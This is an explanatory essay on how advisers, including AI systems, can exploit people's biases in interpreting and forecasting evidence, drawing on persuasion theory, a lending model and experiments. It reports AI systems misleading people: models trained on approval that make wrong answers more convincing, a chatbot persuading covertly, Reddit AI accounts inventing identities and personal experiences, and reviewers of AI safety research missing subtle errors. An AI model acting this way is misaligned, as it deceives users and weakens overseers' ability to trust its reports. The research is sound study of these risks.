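These theories mostly assume that people adopt the best-fitting explanation and ignore the rest. *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) tested this assumption with 300 online participants in the United States. Two "robots" each proposed a way to fill bags A and B with six coloured balls, and a random draw decided which proposal to use. Participants then saw one ball from a randomly chosen bag and judged how likely that bag was to be A. The screen showed the correct answer under each robot's proposal, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each one.

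In one task, a purple ball meant a 25% chance of bag A under the first proposal and 83% under the second. The second proposal made a purple ball more likely, but only by a ratio of three to two, so the correct answer was 60%. Someone who used only the best-fitting proposal would say 83%. After an orange ball, the first proposal fitted better and gave 62.5%, while the correct answer was 43%. That person would therefore favour bag A after either colour.

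Across seven tasks, 33% of answers were within two percentage points of the best-fitting proposal's answer. Another 18% gave the two proposals equal weight, as if the ball was no evidence of which one was in use, and 12% followed the worse-fitting one. Only 8% matched the correct answer. The errors partly cancelled out, so the average answer was only about five points from the correct one, and checking only averages would have missed most of the bias.

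In 300 cases, a participant saw both colours with the same pair of proposals. In half of these, the participant's belief moved in the same direction after both colours, as Aina's theory predicts. Random error doesn't explain this well. In a follow-up, this happened in 55% of cases when the proposals pointed in opposite directions and 9% when they pointed the same way.

People don't always choose a single explanation. Aina and Schneider note that *Causal Narratives*, by Kendall and Charles, found people averaging across competing stories about what causes what. The robots also had no stake in the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people treat an explanation from someone who wants to sell them something.

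In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied that situation with participants acting as financial advisers and investors. Advisers whose interests differed from those of the investors offered self-serving explanations of a company's record, tailored to fit the data. These explanations shifted investors' beliefs about the company's future, and investors were more convinced by explanations that fit the data well. Aina reports that advisers had less influence in a version where they couldn't tailor the explanation to the data the investor saw, which supports the idea that hindsight gives them an advantage. The advisers were human, and experiments with AI-written arguments are separate evidence.

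### When explainers compete

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, letting a second adviser challenge the first can leave the shopper at her prior, the belief she held before seeing the evidence. Competition rewards explanations that fit the evidence well, and the best fit comes from saying that the evidence was bound to turn out as it did, whether the product is good or bad. Because this explanation gives the evidence a probability of 100% in both cases, it leaves her belief unchanged. If one adviser wants her to be more confident and another wants her to be less, and she will consider any explanation, Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that she must end up exactly at her prior. At any other belief, one of the advisers could win her over with an explanation that fits better and moves her back towards her prior.

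Having two opposing advisers stops either one from misleading the shopper about which way the evidence points, but it also stops her from learning from good evidence. After two independent favourable reviews, she should be 84% sure that a gadget is good and would gain 24 dollars on average by buying it. With two opposing advisers, she stays at 25% and doesn't buy.

An honest adviser who gives the true explanation can easily lose to a rival, because random events often fit the true explanation poorly. In the entrepreneur example, if the investor will consider any explanation, a rival can move her belief to 99% when the opponent tells the truth. If the opponent instead offers a false explanation that fits better and leads to the correct belief, the rival can move her only to 76%. Uncomfortably, this suggests that an AI built to protect people from misleading explanations might do better by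 misdescribing the evidence.

Aina and Schneider's follow-up provides some evidence that people don't choose the right answer just because it is available. They added a third robot whose proposal, in one task, gave exactly the correct answer. Across the tasks, about 10% of answers matched the third robot's proposal, while 28% matched the best-fitting proposal. A proposal that blends two others can never fit better than the better of the two. But nobody argued for the third proposal or explained why a close fit can mislead, so the result doesn't show that a good second opinion would fail.

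The order in which advisers speak can also matter. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, if a prosecutor speaks first and her explanation sinks in, she can sometimes move a jury so far towards conviction that no later explanation from the defence can bring it back. The neutralising effect depends entirely on the advisers wanting different things. If every shopping assistant earns a commission on the same product, a shopper who consults three of them may hear three explanations that all favour buying it, and will adopt whichever fits the evidence best.

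## Profiting from what people wrongly expect to learn

In the examples so far, the adviser profited from what the shopper believed after seeing some evidence. But she also makes decisions before the evidence arrives, such as whether to subscribe to a service, pay for a report, stop looking for reviews or let an adviser decide for her. Each time, she has to guess what she would learn. If she guesses wrong, an adviser can profit even if she reads every signal correctly.

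Someone who sells information profits when a customer expects to learn too much from it, as with the shopper who paid 8 dollars for a report that couldn't change her mind. If an adviser earns commission, it profits when the customer expects to learn too little from other sources.

### Stopping a search and handing over a decision

Suppose an adviser's recommendation has left the shopper 60% sure that a gadget is good, so she is only just willing to buy it. She could first read one more independent review. A favourable review would raise her confidence to 86%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 27%. She would buy only if the review was favourable, which has a 56% chance of happening, so the review is worth $14.40 to her. Reading it takes time she values at $5, so she should read it.

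But she expects the review to move her estimate only to 65% or 55%. If she were right, the review would be worth 2.40 dollars to her, so she skips it and buys. The adviser gets a certain sale instead of a 56% chance of one, and she gives up 9.40 dollars on average. She interprets the recommendation correctly, and her only mistake is underestimating how much the review would change her estimate.

Delegation works in a similar way. Suppose the shopper is 25% sure that a gadget is good, and she could find out for certain from a free test report. Reading it and deciding for herself would be worth 10 dollars to her, but she wrongly expects the report to be inconclusive, so she thinks keeping the decision is worth nothing. An AI agent offers her a dollar to let it read the report and order on her behalf. It buys every good gadget and two in nine bad ones, so her average gain from the purchases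 is zero. By accepting, she gets 1 dollar instead of 10, while the agent makes a sale 41.7% of the time instead of 25%.

In these invented examples the price of the gadget is fixed. A seller who also sets prices can do more.

### A lender who knows what a borrower expects

Bohren and Hauser (2023), in *Optimal Lending Contracts with Retrospective and Prospective Bias*, study a borrower whose project is equally likely to be good or bad. Neither she nor the lender knows which. Events happen in this order:

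1. The lender offers an interest rate r and an up-front fee c, and she decides whether to pay the fee for access to credit.
2. If she pays, she sees a signal about the project and forms a belief x that it is good.
3. She borrows an amount I and invests all of it.
4. A good project brings in 2√I and a bad one brings in nothing. She repays (1 + r)I either way.

The lender knows how the borrower will read the signal and what she expects to believe. We can find the best contract for him by working backwards from her borrowing decision.

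At step 3, she expects to earn 2x√I − (1 + r)I from borrowing I. This is highest when √I = x/(1 + r), so she borrows x²/(1 + r)², which is four times as much if her belief x doubles. She expects to gain x²/(1 + r).

At step 1, she doesn't yet know x, so she averages over the beliefs she thinks she might reach. Let E be the average of x² that she expects, and A the average that will really arise. She will pay any fee up to E/(1 + r), and the lender charges exactly that. His interest income depends on what she really borrows, so it depends on A:

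lender's profit = E/(1 + r) + rA/(1 + r)²

Writing u for 1/(1 + r) turns this into (A + E)u − Au², which peaks at u = (A + E)/(2A). The best contract for the lender is therefore:

r = (A − E)/(A + E)

c = E(A + E)/(2A)

Suppose the lender starts with an interest rate of zero and cuts it slightly. The fee the borrower is willing to pay rises in proportion to how much she expects to borrow, while his interest income falls in proportion to how much she actually borrows. He therefore gains by cutting the rate and raising the fee if she expects to borrow more than she will, and by doing the opposite if she expects to borrow less.

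### What the forecast error costs her

Bohren and Hauser then assume that she reads the signal correctly and that her posterior is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes A one third. A parameter θ describes her forecast, which is accurate at θ = 1. Below 1, she expects sharper information than she will get, so her forecast puts too much probability on posteriors near 0 or 1. Above 1, she expects vaguer information and puts too much on posteriors near one half. Her forecast averages to the prior of one half at every θ, and E is 1/4 + 1/(8θ + 4).

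In an online appendix, Bohren and Hauser simplify the rate to (θ − 1)/(7θ + 5) and the fee to (θ + 1)(7θ + 5)/(8(2θ + 1)²). The profits and gains below follow from the same model. One unit of money is what she would make at zero interest if she were certain the project was good.

| | Expects sharper information (θ = 0.5) | Accurate forecast (θ = 1) | Expects vaguer information (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
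| Interest rate | −5.9% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Up-front fee | 0.398 | 0.333 | 0.285 |
| Lender's profit | 0.376 | 0.333 | 0.301 |
| Borrower's true average gain | −0.044 | 0 | 0.032 |

In all three cases, she thinks she will break even.

The borrower with θ = 0.5 expects to borrow 0.423 on average but borrows 0.376, so she pays a high fee for cheap credit that she uses less than she planned. This is exploitation in the strict sense. If the lender had ignored her bias, he would have offered a rate of zero and a fee of 0.333, and she would have accepted and broken even. Instead she loses 0.044, almost all of which goes to him.

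The unusual interest rate adds very little to the lender's profit. If he kept the rate at zero and raised the fee to 0.375, he would earn 0.375. Cutting the rate to −5.9% adds only 0.001. An adviser could therefore make nearly all the profit with an ordinary-looking rate, which would make forecast exploitation harder to detect from prices.

The borrower with θ = 2 ends up better off. She thinks credit at a zero rate is worth only 0.300, so she would have turned down the contract for an unbiased borrower, and the lender has to lower the fee to attract her. He recovers some of the difference through interest, since she borrows about 11% more than she planned, but she borrows only when the evidence justifies it. She resembles the participants in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment, who learned more from their own behaviour than they had expected to.

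For a project of a given size, the loss from a forecast error is limited, because the most anyone can expect is to become certain. As θ approaches zero, the rate falls toward −20%, the fee rises toward 0.625 and her average loss approaches 0.208.

### When she misreads the signal as well

If the borrower misreads the signal but accurately forecasts the beliefs she will reach, E equals A and the lender's best rate is zero, as it is for an unbiased borrower. Bohren and Hauser prove that only the fee changes. It rises if her beliefs are more spread out than the correct ones, as happens when she overreacts, and falls if they are less spread out.

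The earlier three-signal example shows how the two biases combine. A high, empty or low signal should leave her 70%, 50% or 30% sure that the project is good. If she overreacts, she ends up 90%, 50% or 10% sure. Half of all signals are empty. She may forecast this correctly, or she may expect only 10% or as many as 80% to be empty.

| How she reads the signal | Share of empty signals she expects | Rate | Fee | Lender's profit | Her true average gain |
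|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50% (accurate) | 0% | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0 |
| Overreacts | 50% (accurate) | 0% | 0.330 | 0.330 | −0.080 |
| Overreacts | 10% | −8.8% | 0.432 | 0.397 | −0.158 |
| Overreacts | 80% | 7.8% | 0.261 | 0.284 | −0.030 |

With an accurate forecast, the overreactor loses 0.080. The lender gains 0.060 of that, and the remaining 0.020 is wasted because she borrows too much after a high signal and too little after a low one. Her loss roughly doubles if she expects too few empty signals, and falls by more than half if she expects too many, because then she won't pay much to get in.

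The last three borrowers misread the signal in exactly the same way, but the lender offers each a different contract. So a lender who knew only how a borrower updates on the signal could not price her loan.

The borrower's interpretation bias can change the rate if she doesn't allow for it in her forecast. Suppose she slants every signal towards "good" but expects her beliefs to average to the prior. She will borrow more than she foresees, so the lender raises the rate and lowers the fee. He would offer the same kind of contract to someone who reads signals correctly but expects too little from them. An observer can't tell from the terms alone which bias he is responding to.

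### Which results depend on the model

The zero rate for an unbiased borrower comes from assuming that lending costs nothing and that the lender can take all the value through the fee. If the lender had to pay for its funds, the baseline for comparison would be a rate that covers that cost.

The link between confidence and the rate depends on her loan growing with the square of her belief, which makes the average loan larger when a forecast contains more extreme beliefs. If her loan were proportional to her belief, every forecast that averaged to the prior would imply the same average loan, and the lender would have no reason to change the rate. The fee could still change, because information would still be worth more to someone who expected to learn more from it.

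The negative rate also works only if she has to invest everything she borrows. Otherwise she could borrow a large sum at −5.9%, keep it as cash and repay 94 cents on the dollar.

Bohren and Hauser's lender has no competitors. If competition reduced lenders' profits to zero, the borrower with θ = 0.5 would still get the −5.9% rate, but her fee would fall from 0.398 to 0.022. She would gain 0.332 on average, almost as much as the 0.333 that an unbiased borrower would gain in the same market. This calculation assumes that borrowers compare contracts and that every lender knows their bias.

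The lender also has to identify the bias correctly. Credit at −5.9% would be worth only 0.354 to an unbiased borrower, so she would refuse to pay 0.398 for it. A lender who had to offer everyone the same one of these two contracts would choose the one for overconfident borrowers only if at least 89% of his customers were overconfident. An AI service that talks to each customer before quoting a price could avoid this problem if the conversation revealed what she expected to learn.

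### Extending the model to an AI service

Nobody has tested the lending model on AI services. The closest match is a service that charges people to join, gives them its analysis and then charges them to act on it. For example, an AI investment assistant might charge a membership fee, which corresponds to the origination fee, and a commission on each dollar invested, which corresponds to the interest rate.

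A customer who expects every analysis to give her a clear answer also expects to invest large sums. In the model, the seller should offer her an expensive membership with a low commission, or even a rebate. A customer who doubts that the analysis will tell her much should get free entry and a high commission. The second offer is the better one in the model for a customer who reads the analysis correctly, though people tend to be more suspicious of it. A customer who overreacts to the analysis can lose money under either offer.

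This account fits less well when a service charges for each answer. The customer pays before she sees the answer, so her forecast affects the price of each answer as well as the price of entry. Services also have ordinary reasons for these prices, such as the cost of running a model or customers' preference for predictable bills.

Bohren and Hauser's lender takes the borrower's forecast as given and has no control over the signal, but an AI adviser could influence both. It could raise a client's expectations with a demonstration that shows only its most decisive answers, and it could supply weaker evidence once she had paid. Either tactic would add to her loss, though the model gives no estimate of how much.

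### Whether people pay the right price for information

Laboratory evidence suggests that people overvalue some information and undervalue other information. In *Belief updating and the demand for information*, Ambuehl and Li (2018) found that people's valuations rose too little as signals became more informative, so they undervalued high-quality information. They also disproportionately preferred information that might make them certain. A seller could cater to that preference by describing a report as conclusive.

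Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three signals about which of two decks a card came from. A signal wasn't worth its price if it should have raised a participant's confidence from 50% to less than 57%. Most participants still bought at least one when it should have raised their confidence only to 55%, or even to 52.5%. When a signal should have raised it to 73%, the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Some may have been curious or have avoided the extreme options of zero and three, though Augenblick and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the results. An adviser selling information to these people would earn more from many weak tips than from a few strong reports.

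People also stop searching too soon. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators could buy signals about job candidates and bought 2.3 per candidate on average. Someone who updated correctly would always have bought at least three, but the evaluators bought fewer in 54% of cases. Given the beliefs they reported when they stopped, another signal would have been worth more than 50 cents in about half of cases and more than a dollar in a third, even though signals were fairly cheap and quick to get.

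None of this evidence isolates forecast bias. A person who barely reacts to strong evidence is right to pay little for it, because it won't change what she does. Ambuehl and Li attribute both of their findings mainly to how people update, which suggests that participants' demand for information roughly matched how they would use it. Their bias seems to lie more in interpreting evidence than in forecasting their response to it. In Augenblick and colleagues' data, people who bought more signals also moved their beliefs slightly further on other questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

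### Whether people foresee being persuaded

Someone who agrees to use an AI adviser is also predicting how much it will change her views. There is little research on whether people predict this accurately, and most of it measures something slightly different.

*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) makes the most direct comparison, between how much information people predict they will need to decide and how much they use. Some participants received information piece by piece and stopped when they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample first and predicted how many pieces they would need. The predictions were too high. Someone who makes this mistake might buy ten reports and decide after two. She might also start talking to an adviser believing she will keep an open mind for longer than she does. But a forecast of how soon she will decide isn't enough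 to predict her decision.

People may not learn from past persuasion if they don't notice it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which readers were mostly unaware that a text had changed their beliefs and misremembered what they had thought before, regardless of how well they understood or recalled the text. The beliefs were mostly moderate, and the results might differ for strongly held beliefs. The research also concerns readers' memory rather than their forecasts.

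Voters face a similar problem when pollsters ask them early in a campaign what matters to them. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* describes how a poll taken four months before a North Carolina election set the topics for news coverage, which it argues is a problem if people's priorities change quickly.

People expect persuasion to work better on others than on themselves. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much bots posing as humans influence them and other people. They rated the influence on others higher, and the gap grew slightly after they had encountered some bots. If the participants were typical, the two averages should have been about the same, so at least some participants misjudged the influence. But we can't tell from the ratings whether they underestimated the effect on themselves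 or overestimated it on others.

Experts can be wrong about AI advice too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions with or without a chatbot that tended to favour whatever the participant was already inclined to do. The chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome had expected it to push them further apart. These experts overestimated a danger, and they were predicting other people's choices rather than their own.

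In the same experiment, after hearing each task and before making a choice, participants said how much they wanted to use the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that they wanted it more for tasks where it did less to move people away from their initial leanings. This is mildly reassuring about how people choose when to consult AI, though it doesn't show what they expected to believe afterwards.

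The effect of AI persuasion would be hard to forecast well because it depends so much on circumstances. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. This had little effect on their views. Some of the other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which had a large effect. The subject rarely came up naturally, so a user would have to predict both how often it would arise and how far each conversation would move her. The frequency corresponds to the share of empty signals, which the overreacting borrower got wrong in the three-signal example.

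Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment on work came close to measuring forecasts of this kind, but there seems to be no similar experiment on conversations with AI. The lending model lets us calculate the value of a forecast error, but nobody knows how large the typical AI user's error is, or whether she expects to learn too much or too little.

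## What AI systems have been shown to do

The calculations so far assumed that the adviser knew a person's bias exactly. To show that a real AI system exploits a bias, a study would have to establish that people have the bias, that the system's advice changes in response to it, and that people do worse than they would with a system that ignored it. No study seems to have established all three with a language model and real people. Existing studies each tested some part of this, often on simulated people.

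### Learning a bias from purchases

An adviser has to find a bias before it can adapt to it, and Pan and colleagues worked out how quickly it could do so by watching what someone buys. Their main example is the underreacting shopper described earlier, who gives the evidence a weight of 70%, so she buys only if a recommendation raises the correct probability to 75%. The adviser knows that her prior is 25% and that she buys when her own estimate reaches 60%, but it doesn't know the weight, so it can't tell that it should aim for 75%.

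The adviser loses far fewer sales by aiming too high than by aiming too low. If it aims for 76%, the buyer buys whatever it recommends, and it sells 32.9% of products instead of 33.3%, but if it aims for 74%, she buys nothing. The adviser learns something only when it makes a recommendation, which at these levels happens about once every three products. Over those three products, it loses about a hundredth of a sale by aiming for 76% and almost a whole sale, 74 times as much, by aiming for 74%.

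Binary search, the halving method described earlier, doesn't account for this difference and can fail often. Pan and colleagues' method starts with evidence strong enough to persuade anyone who can be persuaded, then weakens it in steps until the shopper declines. It then returns to the last level at which she bought and starts another pass, with a step that is the square of the previous one. Measured in the weight she gives to evidence, the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Four passes narrow this shopper's cutoff to between 74.9% and 75.2%. They take 18 recommendations, four of which she declines, spread over about 55 products.

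Each pass contains at most one failure, and squaring the step keeps the number of passes small. Finding her weight to within one part in a million takes six passes, and one part in a trillion takes seven. Binary search would need about 20 and 39 guesses, respectively. The cautious guesses also add little to the total loss, because a smaller step means more guesses but a smaller loss on each. Over T products, the adviser's total loss, compared with an adviser that knew her bias from the start, therefore grows only in proportion to log log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate.

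This is a mathematical result with a supporting simulation, and it assumes a very cooperative shopper. Her bias never changes, she always acts on it exactly, and she knows the adviser's policy each time it changes. Pan and colleagues leave noisy responses as an open problem. The shopper also never declines a product to get better evidence next time, although she would have a reason to, because if the adviser came to think she was barely persuadable, it would have to tell her almost everything.

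Learning is also harder when people have sources the seller can't see, as in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*. A refusal could then mean that the seller's evidence was too weak or that the customer had read a bad review, so the seller has to repeat a policy many times and estimate how often people buy. The paper's algorithm limits the growth of total loss to roughly T^(3/4). When T is a million, T^(3/4) is about 30,000, whereas log log T is about 3. Both figures leave out constants, and a better algorithm may exist.

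There is some evidence that a machine can learn to steer people by training on records of human choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, trained one neural network to imitate how people learn from rewards and then trained an adversary against that network. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary controlled when each option gave a reward. It had to assign both options the same number of rewards, yet people chose the option it was trained to promote about 70% of the time. The experiment shows that a system can exploit regularities in people's choices without anyone first naming the bias. But the adversary controlled rewards in a simple game, so the experiment doesn't show that a conversational adviser could do the same with evidence.

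### Whether the underreactor loses

Pan and colleagues also prove that, in their model, persuasion never leaves the underreacting person worse off on average than no advice would. When she is only choosing whether to buy, she is protected for the same reason as with fixed bets. Her belief moves only part of the way to the correct posterior, so any purchase a recommendation persuades her to make is better than she thinks.

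She can still be exploited in the strict sense, which compares an adviser that adapts to her bias with one that ignores it. In another of their examples, a buyer who is 10% sure that a product is good can place no order, a small one or a large one. (The numbers are theirs, but the story is added here.) A small order gains her 4 if the product is good and loses her 1 if it is bad, so she places one once she is at least 20% sure. A large order gains her 54 or loses her 51, so she switches to one at 50%. The adviser earns 2 on a small order and 10 on a large one.

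An adviser that assumes the buyer is unbiased presents evidence that would make her 50% sure, enough for a large order. But she gives the evidence only a third of its proper weight, so she ends up 23% sure and places a small order. An adviser that knows her weighting can work out that even proof wouldn't make her 50% sure. It therefore seeks a small order, using the weakest evidence that will produce one, which would make an unbiased buyer 40% sure. The adviser's average earnings rise from 0.40 to 0.50, and the buyer's average gain falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

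If her weight were one fifth, adapting to her bias would help her instead. She would order nothing from the adviser that ignored her bias and gain 0.33 on average from the one that allowed for it. An auditor who finds that an adviser has learned someone's bias therefore still has to check whether this helps or harms that person.

### Language models persuading other models

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one language model tries to change another's stance on a claim taken from online debates. In the main evaluation, the receiver was always a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger persuaders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted its stance further and were more adaptive in what they disclosed. An even smaller model became comparable to much larger persuaders after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for shifting the receiver's stance. The improvement carried over to other receivers.

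These results show that persuasion improves when developers reward it. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because the experiment treated the receiving model as an approximately rational reader and did not give it a known bias. The study's 45 human participants read 149 transcripts and judged whether the receiving model had changed its position sensibly, but they were not targets of persuasion themselves.

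Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, varied the bias of a simulated court. They took trials from London's Old Bailey, had a prosecutor present the evidence in three instalments, and gave the model playing the court an equation for updating its belief in the defendant's guilt. The equations included Bayes' rule, linear underreaction and the Grether formula. Large models followed them fairly well. After the most incriminating third of the evidence, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when told to follow Bayes' rule, and in 26% when given an equation that made it underreact. Small models often failed to follow the equations until Cheng and colleagues trained them to.

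They then trained small models as prosecutors. Some practised only against courts that followed Bayes' rule, and others against courts with a mixture of biases. Those trained against biased courts moved beliefs between 2.5% and 12% further on new cases, even when the court was GPT-5-mini, a model they hadn't trained against. Case studies suggest they had learned to emphasise causal links, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully.

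Practising on biased readers makes a model more persuasive, at least to other models. The comparison doesn't show whether a prosecutor identified the reader's bias or just learned arguments that work on most readers. A better argument can also leave the reader better informed. The readers also had biases of their own. Every model convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

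In one part of the study, Cheng and colleagues fitted the Grether formula to the verdicts in 446 historical court sessions and gave the fitted numbers to language models. With these numbers, the stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better than they did with only a description of the judge's persona. This is modest evidence that a language model can use a bias estimated from somebody's past decisions to predict later ones. An adviser could use such predictions to choose which evidence to present, but the study didn't test this.

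### Language models persuading people

Current AI systems are more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares the average change in agreement with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

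| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and they could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

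The AI seems to have won by saying more. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

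People were poor at noticing which claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This looks like an interpretation bias, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones should discount all of them by the share she expects to be false, and again because her partner chose only claims that favoured one side. She could do both correctly and still find 37 claims more convincing than 12. Policy opinions have no correct posterior to compare hers with, so the experiment can't show whether a 14-point change was too large. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why the number of claims matters. More claims might add evidence, make people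 more likely to meet the one argument that persuades them, or simply make a case look strong.

Most of the change in opinions didn't last. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fading matters less to an adviser that needs to influence only one decision. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, though the charity had already received the first donations.

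Persuasiveness also varies between AI systems. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models with 19,145 participants. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

An adviser also needs an opportunity to persuade. In the field experiment on universal basic income described earlier, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month, those effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

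Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. But even among people the chatbot argued with, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People with the most natural openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The small effect of such short mentions fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the volume of claims.

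Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their trust in it and their use of it during the experiment didn't change detectably.

This reassurance doesn't extend to shopping, because someone who asks an assistant which kettle to buy has already raised the subject, whereas a political chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, where everyone had come to choose a book, the share who picked a sponsored one more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The political chatbot also adapted only to which side each person was on, not to how they read evidence.

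Another covert deployment shows which tactics a system may use when its operators select for persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For each reply, language models wrote sixteen candidates and another model chose the best one to post. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. After complaints, Reddit banned the accounts and allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments.

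Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded all 1,532 comments. The AI claimed an identity, such as a professional role or group membership, in 43% of them and appealed to personal experience in 65%. These claims fall outside the theory of persuasion described earlier, in which the adviser selects among true pieces of evidence, because an AI that invents a career as a trauma counsellor is making evidence up.

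Many comments also had features that encourage people to misjudge evidence. About 44% relied on vivid or memorable examples, and 20% drew broad conclusions from a few cases. Only 1.4% encouraged readers to neglect base rates, even though that bias is prominent in the theory. Jaidka and Ahmed coded the text, not its effect on readers, so these figures don't show that a tactic worked or that anybody reasoned badly. The released data also don't identify which comments used personal information, so nobody can use them to check whether the AI matched its tactics to the reader.

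### Reading confidence as accuracy

The way an AI system words an answer also gives people evidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes research that found that models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. A person who takes those expressions at face value trusts the answer too much, like the shopper who treated a signal worth 70% as if it were worth 90%.

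Asking the model how sure it is may not help much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence that models gave to answers on a standard multiple-choice test when the answers appeared to be their own and when they appeared to be the user's. Every model gave more confidence to answers presented as its own, and this higher confidence was a less accurate guide to which answers were right. If models were simply flattering the user, they should have favoured the user's answers. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show how far this distorted confidence misleads users.

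Overconfidence of this kind isn't necessarily strategic, since a system may sound equally certain with everyone rather than exploit a weakness it has found. It would be strategic in the sense used here if the system sounded more certain with people who respond to certainty, or if training had made it sound certain because people reward certainty.

### What training on approval rewards

When developers train a model on ratings from people who misread evidence, the training rewards answers that fit the misreading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by training models on such ratings, without telling them to mislead anyone, and then asking people to judge under a time limit whether the answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%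 on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

Wen and colleagues' study and Williams and colleagues' experiment, described at the start, together come close to showing the full mechanism of exploitation, but neither shows all of it. Wen and colleagues used real participants but didn't show that the model treated them differently according to their errors. Williams and colleagues' model did target vulnerable users, but these were simulated and had a conspicuous weakness.

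Newer results suggest that ratings could push today's systems toward overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* names people's preference for confident answers as one cause of overconfidence in models. If so, the raters' bias also affects other users, because the raters' preferences shape the answers those users receive.

In the basic income experiment, the researchers generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same 437 opening messages and scored both with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This suggests that training a persuasive system on such scores would favour subtle persuasion over obvious persuasion. The comparison didn't include replies that weren't meant to persuade, so it doesn't show that training would introduce persuasion in the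 first place.

### When the person being advised is checking an AI

People who check AI systems also have to interpret evidence, some of which now comes from AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe and human reviewers judge the results. They argue that the reviewers could be confident and wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

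One reason is that training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They find 55 errors and miss 45. Now suppose training eliminates each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. That leaves 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and reviewers find 12.5 on average and miss 32.5. The number they find has fallen by 77%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 28%. Reviewers who judged the reports by how many errors they found would think the improvement was much larger than it was. (The numbers are invented. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training made matters worse outright.)

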